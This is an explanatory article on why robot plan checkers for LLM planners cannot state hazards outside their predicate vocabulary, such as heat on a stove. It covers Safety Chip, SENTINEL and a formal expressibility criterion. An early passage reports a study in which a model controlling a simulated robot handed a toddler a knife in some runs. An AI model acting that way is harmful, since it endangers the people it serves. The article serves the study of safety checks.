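# Hazards that a robot safety specification's fixed predicate vocabulary cannot express

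## How does a formal check of a robot's plan work, and what is its vocabulary?

Many experimental household robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text, turns "put the salmon away" into a sequence of actions, which the robot's controllers carry out. Because the model can pick a dangerous action, some engineers add a plan checker, a second program that tests the sequence against formal safety rules before or during execution. These rules can only use a fixed list of statements that the checker can evaluate, such as "the stove is switched on" or "the cup is on the table". This list is the specification's vocabulary. If the vocabulary cannot describe a hazard, no rule can forbid it, and better checking does not help.

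Robot planning has advanced quickly. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT Astra, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, to direct a humanoid robot. The model receives camera images, picks a ready-made skill such as walking somewhere or opening a drawer, receives the result and picks again. The robot gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled milk cartons in a kitchen it had no training data from.

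A robot that tidies well can still make unsafe choices. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, ran five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in the written versions, but in the simulator Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in a home, but it shows why a separate check might be useful. A rule against carrying a knife to the child would have stopped those runs, provided the checker could represent the knife, the child and the distance between them.

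*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of LLM agents, including robots, and puts the problem in a common form. The model produces a plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ), a finite sequence of actions, and a person supplies a safety property φ in a formal language. The checker determines whether the plan satisfies the property, written π ⊨ φ. It can do this before execution, when it can still reject the whole plan; step by step while the agent acts; or afterwards, when it can only report. According to the review, monitoring during execution is the most mature of the three.

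### From a kitchen to a list of true statements

A predicate is a property or relation with open slots. `is_on(x, y)` is neither true nor false until someone fills in x and y. Filling them with a cup and a table gives `is_on(cup, table)`, which is an atomic proposition, a statement that is either true or false and does not break down into simpler ones. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) also uses the example of a cup on a table, and notes that the truth of such a statement does not depend on where the robot is and changes when a person moves the cup. The vocabulary is all the predicates together with all the objects that may fill their slots.

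The checker also needs a way to find out which propositions are true. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) defines a predicate as a label, a list of the object types its slots accept, and a classifier that returns 1 or 0 for any given state of the world. Working out the truth value from data in this way is called grounding. In a simulator, the classifier can look up the cup's position in memory, but a real robot has to rely on cameras and other sensors and can get the truth value wrong.

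Tumova and colleagues write the whole step as a labelling function, L : X → 2^AP, where X is the set of possible states of the world, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Given a complete state of the kitchen, including every position and temperature, L returns the propositions that are true in that state. If the vocabulary has three propositions, `is_on(cup, table)`, `is_switchedon(stove)` and `is_open(fridge)`, there are 2³ = 8 possible labels, so L sorts all possible kitchen states into at most eight groups. No rule can distinguish between states in the same group, even if the pan on the stove is empty in one and full of smoking oil in another. The proof that some hazards are impossible to state starts from this fact.

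Planning software usually has a convention for facts it has not been given. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard file format for planning problems, a problem file names the objects and lists the propositions, or atoms, that hold at the start. "All other atoms are by definition false", according to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a student guide from Linköping University. This is the closed-world assumption. Soutchanski (2026), in *Automated Planning with Incomplete Open World Models*, distinguishes it from domain closure, a convention that usually accompanies it. Under domain closure, only the objects named in the file exist, so "every object" in a rule means every object on that list. PDDL has domain closure built in.

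The two conventions fail differently. Suppose a tea towel is lying on the stove. If the towel is in the file but its author forgot to list `is_on(towel, stove)`, the checker treats the proposition as false and lets the robot light the burner. If the towel is not in the file, nobody can write the proposition, and even a rule that keeps everything except pans off the stove does not cover the towel. Soutchanski's own planner drops both conventions and treats an unlisted fact as unknown.

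To stop an action before the robot performs it, a checker must also predict what the action will change. Planners commonly describe each action by its preconditions and effects. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "pick" action, which requires an empty hand and a robot at the same location as the object. Its effects are that the hand is no longer empty, the robot is holding the object, and the object has left its old location. In the model, nothing else changes. Xiao and colleagues present this as a starting point that will soon be inadequate in a real home, because it leaves out where many objects are, what they are like and how particular appliances respond.

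### Rules about order

One label describes one moment, while many safety rules concern what may happen before or after what. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for sequences of labels σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. To the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) it adds operators for time. Four matter here:

- `G φ` (always): φ is true at every step from now on. `G ¬is_in(fork, microwave)` keeps the fork out of the microwave for good.
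- `F φ` (eventually): φ is true now or at some later step. `F ¬is_switchedon(stove)` requires that the stove be off at some point.
- `X φ` (next): φ is true one step later. `G (is_open(oven) → X ¬is_open(oven))` prevents the oven door from staying open for two steps in a row.
- `φ U ψ` (until): φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true. `¬is_open(oven) U ¬is_switchedon(oven)` keeps the door shut until the oven is off.

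Only the operators X and U are basic. `φ U ψ` holds at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1. `F φ` is short for "true U φ", and `G φ` is short for `¬F ¬φ`, which means that φ holds at every step from i onward. Every formula, however long, is built from atomic propositions. The operators only relate these propositions in time, so they add no new facts about the kitchen.

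Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but a plan ends, so Dantas and colleagues define plan safety over finite sequences. This matters most for F. In an infinite sequence, a robot could put off closing the fridge indefinitely, and no one could show at any particular moment that it had broken the rule. In a finite plan, the robot must close the fridge by the end of the plan.

### Safety Chip

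In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind around the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The system is a module that engineers can attach to an existing LLM planner, and it works on the planner's choices without access to how the planner makes them.

A person states a rule in English, such as "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge." A language model picks out the phrases that refer to things, and the system matches each phrase to the most similar entry in its list of known objects. A language model then translates the sentence into a formula with letters in place of the objects, `¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C)`, and the system replaces the letters with the matched object names. In the paper's example, these are pie, salmon and freezer. "Fish" becomes salmon and "fridge" becomes freezer because the translation has to use the listed propositions.

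An expert in LTL then reads the formula and confirms or corrects it. Yang and colleagues justify this step by citing Greenman and colleagues, who found that even experts check a formula more easily than they write one. Machine translation alone would be unreliable. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL is a different language from LTL, but the same concern applies to LTL.

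The system joins all the verified formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as it reads each new label. For example, the paper's appendix includes the rule "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book", written as `¬is_grabbed(book) W is_switchedon(coffee_machine)`. W is the weak until, which lets the first part hold forever if the second never happens. With U instead, the robot would have to turn on the coffee machine even if it never picked up the book. The automaton for this rule starts in a waiting state. A label with the coffee machine on moves it to a state where the rule can no longer be broken. A label with the book in the gripper and the coffee machine off moves it to a violation state that it cannot leave.

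The monitor applies this to every action the planner proposes. While the plan is still running, an action passes if the automaton can still reach an accepting state, one in which all the rules stand satisfied. When the planner wants to stop, the automaton has to be in an accepting state already. The paper's appendix includes a sample program for putting salmon in the fridge, and elsewhere the paper gives the rule that whoever opens the fridge must close it. In LTL that is `G (is_open(fridge) → F ¬is_open(fridge))`. Running the rule over the program gives these truth values:

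| After the action | is_grabbed(salmon) | is_open(fridge) | is_in(salmon, fridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk to kitchen, walk to salmon, find salmon | false | false | false |
| grab salmon | true | false | false |
| find fridge | true | false | false |
| open fridge | true | true | false |
| put salmon in fridge | false | true | true |

Opening the fridge passes the check because the robot can still close it later. Stopping after the last row fails because the fridge is still open, and a monitor with this rule would require the robot to close it before stopping. The sample program comes from an experiment whose rules mentioned only rooms, so leaving the fridge open broke none of them.

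When the monitor blocks an action, the planner has to choose again. Blocking alone works poorly because the model still favors similar actions and is likely to pick one. The system therefore sends the language model a separate query containing the rules, the actions so far, the blocked action, and the truth values before and after it, and asks for a short explanation of the violation. It adds the explanation to the planner's prompt as an error message. Yang and colleagues use the automaton to detect violations and the language model only to explain them, because they consider language models too unreliable for detection. They state that the method assumes the truth values and the predicted effects of actions are correct.

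### Seven predicates

Every rule in the study draws on seven predicates: `agent_at(x)`, `is_switchedon(x)`, `is_open(x)`, `is_grabbed(x)`, `is_touched(x)`, `is_on(x, y)` and `is_in(x, y)`. The list follows the planner's own list of actions closely. The robot can walk, switch things on and off, open and close them, grab, touch, put, and put in, and each predicate records the result of one of these. (The two remaining actions, "find" and "look at", have no predicate.)

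The seven predicates yield about 22,000 propositions for a simulated home with the average of 105 objects. The five one-slot predicates give 5 × 105 = 525, and the two relations, with a different object in each slot, give 2 × 105 × 104 = 21,840. Most of these propositions are absurd, such as the fridge being in the salmon. All of them concern where something is, what the robot has done to it, or whether it is open or on.

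### What the experiments measured

Yang and colleagues tested the system in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, on 20 tasks from two simulated homes. Each task had five rules that the robot could obey while still finishing the job, and the researchers applied one to five at a time. To keep the planning easy, they put the correct action sequence into the prompt, under a paraphrased goal. The monitor read its truth values directly from the simulator.

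The first experiment, Four Room, used only `agent_at` and four rooms, with rules like "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom". The second, Mobile Manipulation, used all seven predicates and the full set of objects. Both experiments compared a planner that was not given the rules, a planner with the rules in its prompt in English, and a planner with Safety Chip attached. The second planner also ran with English rules that experts had reworded to match the verified formulas, and the third with formulas that experts had verified. Success means the task ended in the goal state, and safety means the robot never broke a rule on the way.

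| Planner | Four Room: success | Four Room: safety | Mobile Manipulation: success | Mobile Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in English | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in expert English | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unverified | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas verified | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

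In the more realistic experiment, safety was 100% with verified formulas and 56% to 62% with the same rules in English. Wording the English more carefully hardly helped, which suggests that the main problem was not ambiguity but that GPT-4 lost track of the rules. The English figures come from a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to how well 2026 models follow written instructions.

The setup nearly guarantees the 100% safety rate. A run counts as unsafe if it enters a state that the automaton marks as a violation, and the monitor uses perfect information from the simulator to block every action that would lead there. Barring a bug, a verified formula could hardly have scored lower. The 98% success rate is more informative, because it shows that blocking and re-prompting almost never left the planner stuck. The unverified row is also informative, because some of its translations were wrong,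 and a wrong formula both lets real violations through and blocks plans that were fine.

The researchers then ran tests on a physical Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They set two tasks with up to ten rules each and ran each task twice, assuming that no formula was mistranslated and nothing mechanical failed. Safety Chip reached 98% success and 100% safety. The planner with English rules also succeeded 98% of the time but was safe in only 34% of cases. Code as Policies, a method in which the language model writes a control program, succeeded 53% of the time and was safe in 55% of cases. The English-rules planner was safe 75% of the time with fewer than five rules and never safe with more than five. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The two comparison planners went ahead and broke the rules, while Safety Chip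 detected the contradiction and aborted.

### What counted as safe

The appendix prints one of the Spot tasks in full, in which the robot has to deliver a book to the bookshelf. Its ten safety rules include not going to the bedside table before going to the bookshelf, turning on the coffee machine before picking up the book, never picking up the phone, visiting the hallway at most three times, and going to the television after putting the book on the shelf. It is hard to see whom any of these rules protects. That matters little for Yang and colleagues' question, which was whether a planner would follow whatever rules a person gave it. Arbitrary rules test this well because the model cannot rely on common sense. But the safety rate measures only obedience to the listed rules. A planner that had never seen the list was rated safe 30% of the time, and it was not endangering anyone in the other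 70%.

In this run, the planner first directs the robot to the bedside table, where the book is, but the monitor redirects it to the bookshelf. On the way back, the robot passes the lamp and the hallway. Because the monitor tracks truth values during an action as well as at its end, this walk creates new obligations to visit the television and the statue. The monitor then blocks the robot from taking the book until it has dealt with the coffee machine, and twice prevents it from stopping with obligations unmet. The finished plan has 17 actions, compared with five in the prompt's sample solution.

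At the coffee machine, the planner issues the action "touch" and never "switch on". The monitor still lets it take the book afterwards, so the system must have counted the machine as on after a touch. That depends on how the system grounds its predicates, not on the formula. The robot never switches the machine off again in the printed run, which still ends as a safe one. The seven predicates are enough to state the missing rule, `G (is_switchedon(coffee_machine) → F ¬is_switchedon(coffee_machine))`, and the translation prompt even contains its pattern as an example, but nobody had put the rule on the list. However they are combined, the seven predicates cannot express how hot the machine gets in the meantime, because they cannot describe a temperature.

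Later systems have kept the general design and worked on parts other than the vocabulary. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) have the language model translate a command into LTL several times, group the equivalent formulas, adopt the largest group, and then constrain the planner with the result. *SENTINEL* (2025) evaluates household agents against LTL and a related logic that covers branching futures. Yang and colleagues had already listed the vocabulary as future work in 2023, proposing neural networks that would judge whether a proposition is true and "open-vocabulary propositions" that would refer to things not entered in the object list beforehand.

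## When is a hazard impossible to state in a given vocabulary?

No rule can distinguish between states that share a label, which gives an exact test of whether a vocabulary can express a given hazard.

### The criterion

Let H be the set of dangerous states, a subset of all possible states X. L(H) is the set of labels that occur in H, and L⁻¹(L(H)) is the set of all states, dangerous or harmless, that carry one of those labels. It always contains H. A rule can forbid H exactly, with no harmless state forbidden and no dangerous state allowed, if and only if

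L⁻¹(L(H)) = H.

This means that no dangerous state shares its label with a harmless one.

One direction of the proof shows that if some rule forbids exactly the states in H, then no harmless state shares a label with a state in H. Let x be a state in H and y be any state with the same label. The rule forbids x, and whether it forbids a state depends only on the state's label, so it also forbids y. Since the rule forbids only states in H, y must be in H.

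Now suppose that the condition holds. The vocabulary is finite, so L(H) is a finite list of labels. For each label on the list, write a formula that affirms every proposition in the label and denies every other proposition in the vocabulary. Join these formulas with "or" and call the result β. In any given state, β is true exactly when the state's label is on the list, which by the condition means exactly when the state is dangerous. The rule `G ¬β` therefore forbids H and nothing more. (It may be extremely long, since n propositions allow up to 2ⁿ labels.)

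A vocabulary cannot express a hazard if a dangerous state and a harmless state have the same label. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that in effect builds such a pair. In its example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Moving the lamp makes the pitcher fall, although the arm never touches the pitcher. The test keeps the request and the positions of both objects fixed and varies only whether the lamp can pull the pitcher. Suppose a checker uses Safety Chip's seven predicates, and its object list includes the lamp and the pitcher but not the cord. Both versions of the scene then have the same label, so no rule can stop the robot in one and let it work in the other. Adding the cord to the list might help if the classifier for `is_on(cord,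 pitcher)` happened to return 1 for a cord hooked around a handle.

The first half of the proof requires only that the verdict depend on the label alone, so it also applies when a language model gives the verdict. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) describes an earlier safety filter of this sort, in which image-recognition models name the objects in a scene and a language model infers from the names which regions the robot should avoid. The paper states that the language model's context "is bounded by the label set". The model may well advise caution around stoves because they stay hot for a while, but it has to give the same advice whether this particular stove is hot or cold.

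Whether a hazard is expressible depends on the values the classifiers return, not on the names of the predicates. In tests on the Spot robot, Yang and colleagues' system evidently counted the coffee machine as on once the robot had touched it. Someone could likewise build a classifier for `is_switchedon(stove)` that returned 1 whenever the surface was hot. The vocabulary could then express heat under another name, but it could no longer distinguish a stove that was on from one that was cooling.

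### A cloth on a hot stove

Suppose only three things vary in a kitchen: whether the stove is on, whether a cloth is lying on it, and whether the stove's surface is hot. This gives 2³ = 8 states. The vocabulary has two propositions, `is_switchedon(stove)` and `is_on(cloth, stove)`, and none for "hot". The hazard is a cloth on a hot surface, so two of the eight states are dangerous. The last two columns show the effect of two candidate rules, one that always bans the cloth from the stove and one that bans it only while the stove is on.

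| Stove | Cloth on stove | Surface | Dangerous | Cloth banned outright | Cloth banned while stove is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | yes | hot | yes | forbidden | forbidden |
| on | yes | cold | no | forbidden | forbidden |
| off | yes | hot | yes | forbidden | allowed |
| off | yes | cold | no | forbidden | allowed |
| on | no | hot | no | allowed | allowed |
| on | no | cold | no | allowed | allowed |
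| off | no | hot | no | allowed | allowed |
| off | no | cold | no | allowed | allowed |

The outright ban forbids four states, two of them harmless. The narrower rule forbids one harmless state, where someone has just switched the stove on and it has not warmed up, and allows one dangerous state, where the stove is off but still hot.

No other rule does better. The two propositions give four labels, each covering one hot state and one cold state, and a rule about single states can only forbid some of these labels and allow the rest. The two labels without a cloth need not be forbidden. The two with a cloth each cover one dangerous state and one harmless state, so forbidding either label wrongly rules out the harmless state, and allowing it wrongly permits the dangerous one. Whichever labels it forbids, a rule therefore makes at least two mistakes.

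The mistakes are not equally serious. A stove that is on but still cold will be hot within a minute or so, and hardly anyone needs to put a cloth on it before then. But a stove that is off and still hot is common after every meal. When we account for how often each state occurs and how much harm it does, the rule "no cloth while the stove is on" looks worse than the table suggests.

When the criterion fails, the possible compromises lie between two rules. The most permissive rule that allows no dangerous state forbids all of L⁻¹(L(H)), which here is the outright ban. The most restrictive rule that forbids no harmless state forbids only states whose labels never occur outside H. This kitchen has no such labels, so a rule that forbids no harmless state cannot forbid anything.

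The result also depends on which states are possible. If the surface heated and cooled instantly, the stove would be hot exactly when it was on, four of the eight states could not occur, and "no cloth while the stove is on" would be an exact rule. A proposition can stand in for a missing one if the two always have the same truth value. In a real kitchen, their truth values differ while the stove heats up or cools down.

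### Using the past in place of a thermometer

A stove that is off is more likely to be hot if it was on a moment ago, and temporal operators can refer to earlier steps. Suppose, to keep the physics simple, that the surface is hot at a given step exactly when the stove was on during at least one of the three steps before it. Write s for `is_switchedon(stove)` and c for `is_on(cloth, stove)`. Then the rule

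`G (s → (¬X c ∧ ¬X X c ∧ ¬X X X c))`

bans the cloth for three steps after every step at which the stove was on. (Writing `¬X c` instead of `X ¬c` matters at the end of a finite plan, where there is no next step: `¬X c` is then true, as it should be.) If the stove is on at step 2 and off from step 3, the rule keeps the cloth away at steps 3, 4 and 5 and permits it at step 6, when the surface is cold again. It even allows the cloth at the moment somebody switches on a cold stove, provided the robot removes it by the next step. If the surface was cold at the start and every use of the stove appears in the labels, this rule is exact, although the vocabulary still has no word for heat.

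A real stove does not cool in a fixed number of plan steps, because steps such as "walk to kitchen" and "find fridge" each count as one, however long they take. A logic with clock time would fit better. Tumova and colleagues describe metric temporal logic, which keeps the atomic propositions of LTL and attaches time intervals to the operators, so a rule can require the cloth to stay off the stove for twenty minutes after the stove was last on. *SENTINEL* leaves out such rules because current household simulators do not keep time accurately enough. Even twenty minutes is a guess about one stove, since how long the surface stays hot depends on how long the stove was on and at what setting, and the vocabulary includes neither. Tumova and colleagues also describe signal temporal logic, whose basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold. A rule in that logic could require the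 surface to be below 50 °C whenever the cloth is on it, but this needs a temperature reading, which the two-proposition vocabulary lacks.

### The criterion for whole histories

A temporal rule applies to sequences of states, so the criterion has to cover sequences too. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) works this out for robots in general. A complete trace is an infinite record of every state the robot is in, every action it takes and every observation it receives. A task T is the set of complete traces that count as having done the job. A condenser c is a function that turns each complete trace into something else, usually a less detailed record. One condenser keeps only the states, and another keeps only the actions and observations. A third keeps, for each moment, the set of states the robot could be in, given what it has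 done and observed so far.

A task is well-posed under a condenser if

c⁻¹(c(T)) = T,

so that no trace inside T condenses to the same record as a trace outside it. Sakçak and colleagues prove that every task an LTL formula can specify over one of these three records is well-posed under the matching condenser. For the states, the argument is as follows. Take two traces with the same sequence of states that differ only in their actions or observations. A formula about states is true of both or of neither, so the set of traces that satisfy it can never include one and leave out the other. Their Corollary 1 turns this around: if a task is not well-posed under the condenser, no LTL formula over that record specifies it.

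In that paper, each state has its own proposition, so the record of states loses no information about them. A plan checker has a coarser record, the sequence of labels L(x₁), L(x₂), L(x₃) and so on, but the same argument applies. If T is the set of safe histories and some dangerous history has the same label sequence as a safe one, no LTL rule over the vocabulary permits exactly the safe ones. The same holds if T is the set of dangerous histories, because no rule can separate two histories with the same label sequence. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) notes this symmetry for a nearly identical condition in control theory.

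For single states, the criterion guarantees that an exact rule exists. For histories, it is necessary but not sufficient, because LTL cannot express some well-posed tasks. For example, no LTL formula can require something to be true at every even-numbered step while allowing anything at the odd ones, but a small automaton can check this. When a hazard fails the criterion, even a more powerful logic over the same labels cannot express it.

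One of Sakçak and colleagues' examples has the same structure as the stove. A robot stands in a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. It can move one cell left or right, it has no sensor, and it may start anywhere. Its task is to be in cell 1 at some time. The formula F x₁ expresses this task over states, where x₁ is the proposition that the robot is in cell 1. No formula over actions and observations expresses it. A robot that moves right at every step has done the task if it started in cell 1 and never will if it started in cell 2, but its record of actions is the same in both cases. Tracking the set of possible positions adds no information, because the robot can work out that set only from its actions and observations.

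A checker in the kitchen also cannot distinguish histories that differ only in what happened before its record began. Suppose that in one history a person finishes cooking and switches the stove off just before the robot's task starts, and that in another the stove has been off since the day before. In both, the robot puts the cloth on the stove at its second step. The label sequences for the task are identical, with the empty label followed by the label containing only c. The surface is hot in one history and cold in the other, so no temporal rule over these labels can forbid the dangerous history and permit the harmless one. Safety Chip has this limitation because its monitor runs the automaton over the robot's trajectory from the task's first action. A program that estimated the stove's temperature from the same labels would fail for the same reason that position tracking fails in the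 corridor.

The three-step rule handles only some cases in which other people heat the surface during the task. If a sensor reports that someone has switched on the stove, the proposition s becomes true and the rule works as intended. If the checker updates s only from the robot's own actions, or the robot is in another room with no view of the stove, the checker never records the heating. A person can also heat the surface without using the stove, for example by setting down a pan straight from the oven. The seven predicates could express a special rule for that pan, at least if the checker had recorded it in the oven while the oven was on. But the specification would need a separate rule for every other way of making a surface hot, such as with a kettle or a baking tray.

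Tsai and colleagues give an example of a hazard that depends on history. A robot wipes up spilled washable paint with a dark cloth, and a new request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later someone asks it to wipe a light-colored chair. The cloth is folded, so its appearance does not show whether paint remains. A log entry reading "cleaned" does not settle this either, because the robot could have started rinsing without getting the paint out. Their proposed test keeps the final scene the same, varies whether the cleaning was verified, interrupted or only recorded as complete, and measures how much paint ends up on white fabric. A temporal rule such as "do not wipe the chair until the cloth is clean" works only if the labels for the interrupted rinse differ at some point from those for the completed one.

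Sakçak and colleagues also show that a record of states can lack information that a record of observations contains. They give the corridor robot a sensor that reports its distance from the left-hand wall with a random plus or minus sign, and they set the task of receiving at least one negative reading. This task is simple to specify over observations but impossible to specify over states, because the readings can't be recovered from the robot's position. This matters for household rules, where the obvious precaution for the stove is to check it before putting anything down. Safety Chip has no predicate for the action "look at", so runs with and without that check can produce the same labels, and no rule can require the robot to look.

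### The price of a strict rule

When an exact rule is impossible, a specification can still forbid every history that might be dangerous. In the simplified kitchen, this means banning the cloth during the first three steps of every task, `¬c ∧ ¬X c ∧ ¬X X c`, in case someone was cooking just before. This keeps the cloth off a surface that is still hot from cooking before the task, but it also forbids every plan that would put a cloth on a cold stove during those steps. For a stove that takes half an hour to cool, the opening ban would last longer than many household tasks and come close to banning the cloth altogether.

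Control theorists have studied this trade-off in general. Komenda and Masopust (2023), in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*, consider a controller that can block some events in a system but can observe only part of what happens. The desired behavior K is a set of event sequences, L(G) is the set of all sequences the system can produce, and the function P erases the events that the controller cannot observe. K is normal if

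K̄ = P⁻¹[P(K̄)] ∩ L(G),

where K̄ contains the sequences in K together with all their beginnings. This is Sakçak and colleagues' condition in another notation: a possible sequence that looks the same as a permitted one must itself be permitted. If K is not normal, there is always a single largest part of it that is, and a controller can enforce that part. Komenda and Masopust work out how to compute it piece by piece in systems with many components, and use the patient table of an MRI scanner as their case study.

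If K is the set of harmless kitchen histories and the stove can heat up unobserved only before the task begins, the largest enforceable part of K contains the plans that follow both the opening ban and the three-step rule. If the stove can heat up unobserved at any time, it contains no plan that puts the cloth on the stove. This is the outright ban from the table of eight states, and no less strict rule is safe with those observations.

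### 22,365 propositions and none for heat

For a home with 105 objects, Safety Chip's seven predicates give 22,365 atomic propositions and therefore up to 2²²³⁶⁵ labels. Yet none of these propositions changes truth value if the stove heats from 20 °C to 300 °C and everything else in the home stays the same. By the criterion, no rule over them can forbid exactly the states with a cloth on a hot surface, just as no rule over the two propositions in the small example could.

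Adding objects makes the list of propositions much longer without making the hazard of a cloth on a hot stove expressible. With 210 objects, the count rises to 88,830. Adding a single predicate, `is_hot(x)`, to the original vocabulary creates only 105 more propositions, an increase of less than half a percent, and makes the hazard expressible as `G ¬(is_hot(stove) ∧ is_on(cloth, stove))`. A new proposition helps only if it separates dangerous states from harmless ones that the old propositions did not distinguish. A color predicate would add just as many propositions without making the hazard expressible, as would a predicate named `is_hot` whose classifier copied the value of `is_switchedon`.

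A vocabulary can lack a property and still be able to state a hazard that depends on it. The seven predicates cannot express that a fork is metal, but `G ¬is_in(fork, microwave)` is still a good rule, because the fork is metal in every state and the person who writes the rule knows it. An object's name can stand in for its permanent properties as long as everything with that name shares them. If the home has a steel fork and a plastic one and the system calls both "fork", the rule forbids a harmless case along with the dangerous one. The labels have to supply changing properties, such as being hot, wet, full or cracked, because the person writing the rules cannot know in advance when they will hold.

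### Missing predicates, missing rules and wrong readings

Suppose a robot with a plan checker scorches a cloth on a stove. Three faults could have caused this. The vocabulary may have no predicate for heat, so nobody could have written the right rule. The vocabulary may include `is_hot(stove)`, but nobody wrote a rule that uses it. Or the predicate and the rule may both have been in place, but the classifier returned 0 for a hot stove. The remaining sections deal with the first fault, a missing predicate. The other two are easy to mistake for it because the damage looks the same.

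A missing rule is the easiest gap to fix. The Spot robot that left the coffee machine on needed only one more line of LTL. Finding out which rules are missing is harder, but it requires only thinking about hazards and writing them down, with no new sensor or classifier.

Wrong readings are common in practice. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that even a sound check against the right rules does not keep a robot safe if it misreads its surroundings, or if an action has effects that its model does not predict. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how much wrong readings can hurt a planner. Vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a classical planner took the answers as truth values. In a simulated household, this arrangement solved 5% of the tasks, while the same models solved 34% when they chose the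 actions directly from the images. In a world of colored blocks, where the camera shows everything and the answers were more reliable, the arrangement with the planner solved 46% and the models choosing actions directly solved 9%. These figures measure task completion rather than safety, and they average over open-source models that are now well behind the best ones. But the test was generous to the planner, since the simulator supplied the truth about anything out of view.

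Errors add up because a plan depends on many readings. If each reading were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all twenty readings in a plan would be right in only 36% of cases. Newer models still have this difficulty. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports that current models list the objects in an image very reliably, but that deciding which predicates hold is "substantially harder" because the model must work out how the objects relate. If the model overlooks an object, every proposition about that object is also missing from the record.

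The border between a wrong reading and a missing predicate is not sharp. A glass stove top can look the same to an ordinary camera whether it is hot or cold. If a classifier for `is_hot(stove)` has only that image, it must return the same value in both cases, so the labels the checker receives do not distinguish a hot stove from a cold one. The criterion applies to those labels, so the hazard is inexpressible for that robot even though the predicate is on the list. A thermal camera would change this, but a better-trained classifier would not.

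An investigator can tell the faults apart after an accident by asking whether the checker's truth values were correct and, if they were, whether some harmless situation would have produced the same ones. In Tsai and colleagues' example, a free cord and a caught cord give the same correct readings for the lamp and the pitcher, so the vocabulary needs a predicate for the tangle. Tsai and colleagues call the overlooked cord a grounding failure, using the term broadly enough to include relations for which the system has no predicate. If the robot had represented the tangle and pulled the pitcher down anyway, they would look for the fault in a later step, either in how the robot predicted the effect of moving the lamp or in how it formed or enforced the constraint.

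## What can the vocabularies in use today say?

Safety Chip's seven predicates date from 2023, and several later systems can express more. How much more depends on where their predicates came from. Most developers reuse the object states that a simulator stores, the predicates in a planning-domain file, or the skills in a robot's programming interface, rather than starting from a list of hazards and writing a predicate for each.

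### Tags and templates in SENTINEL

*SENTINEL*, a framework for evaluating household agents against temporal logic specifications, takes its propositions from the object metadata and PDDL files that come with simulators. Its developers included only what current simulators can represent faithfully, which excludes hazards that need more detailed physics, such as exposure to heat or the behavior of objects that bend and fold.

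To turn this material into safety rules, two experts built a database of object categories by hand, one labeling and the other checking. Ovens, microwaves and stoves received the tag DANGEROUS_APPLIANCE, computers and televisions SOPHISTICATED_ELECTRONICS, and water and oil LIQUID. Four specialists then wrote rule templates in LTL with tags in place of object names, for example:

- `G (ON(<Dangerous_Appliance>) → F OFF(<Dangerous_Appliance>))`: anything dangerous that is on must go off at some point.
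- `G ¬NEXT_TO(<Liquid>, <Sophisticated_electronics>)`: no liquids beside electronics.
- `G ¬ONTOP(<Sharp>, <Sittable>)`: nothing sharp on a seat.
- `G (HOT(<Liquid>) → ¬DRINK(<Liquid>))`: no drinking a hot liquid.

For each new scene, a program looks up the objects present and substitutes them for the tags. A kitchen with a stove and a washing machine gets two copies of the appliance rule, and a home with six liquids and three electronic devices gets 18 copies of the rule about liquids.

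Tags save a lot of writing and protect against the gaps that come from naming objects one at a time. In one test, a real robot arm had to heat corn in a microwave that already had an aluminum can inside, while the matching simulation used a spoon instead of the can. The rule referred to metal in the microwave, so it covered both, whereas a rule that named the spoon would have missed the can.

But tags do not let rules distinguish more states, because after substitution the rules contain only particular objects and the simulator's usual states and relations. A tag applies to a whole category at all times, so a sealed water bottle beside a laptop breaks the same rule as an open glass. One of the printed sample tasks includes a rule that salt must be clean before it goes into the pot, because the template for food applies to salt.

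### Ten object states and a hot drink

*SENTINEL* also tests whether a language model can translate a safety rule from English into LTL. The prompt restricts the model to ten object states: closed, open, on, off, dirty, clean, plugged in, plugged out, sitting and lying. The first eight are four pairs of opposites, so apart from posture the states describe four yes-or-no facts about an object. Relations such as "on top of" are in a separate list.

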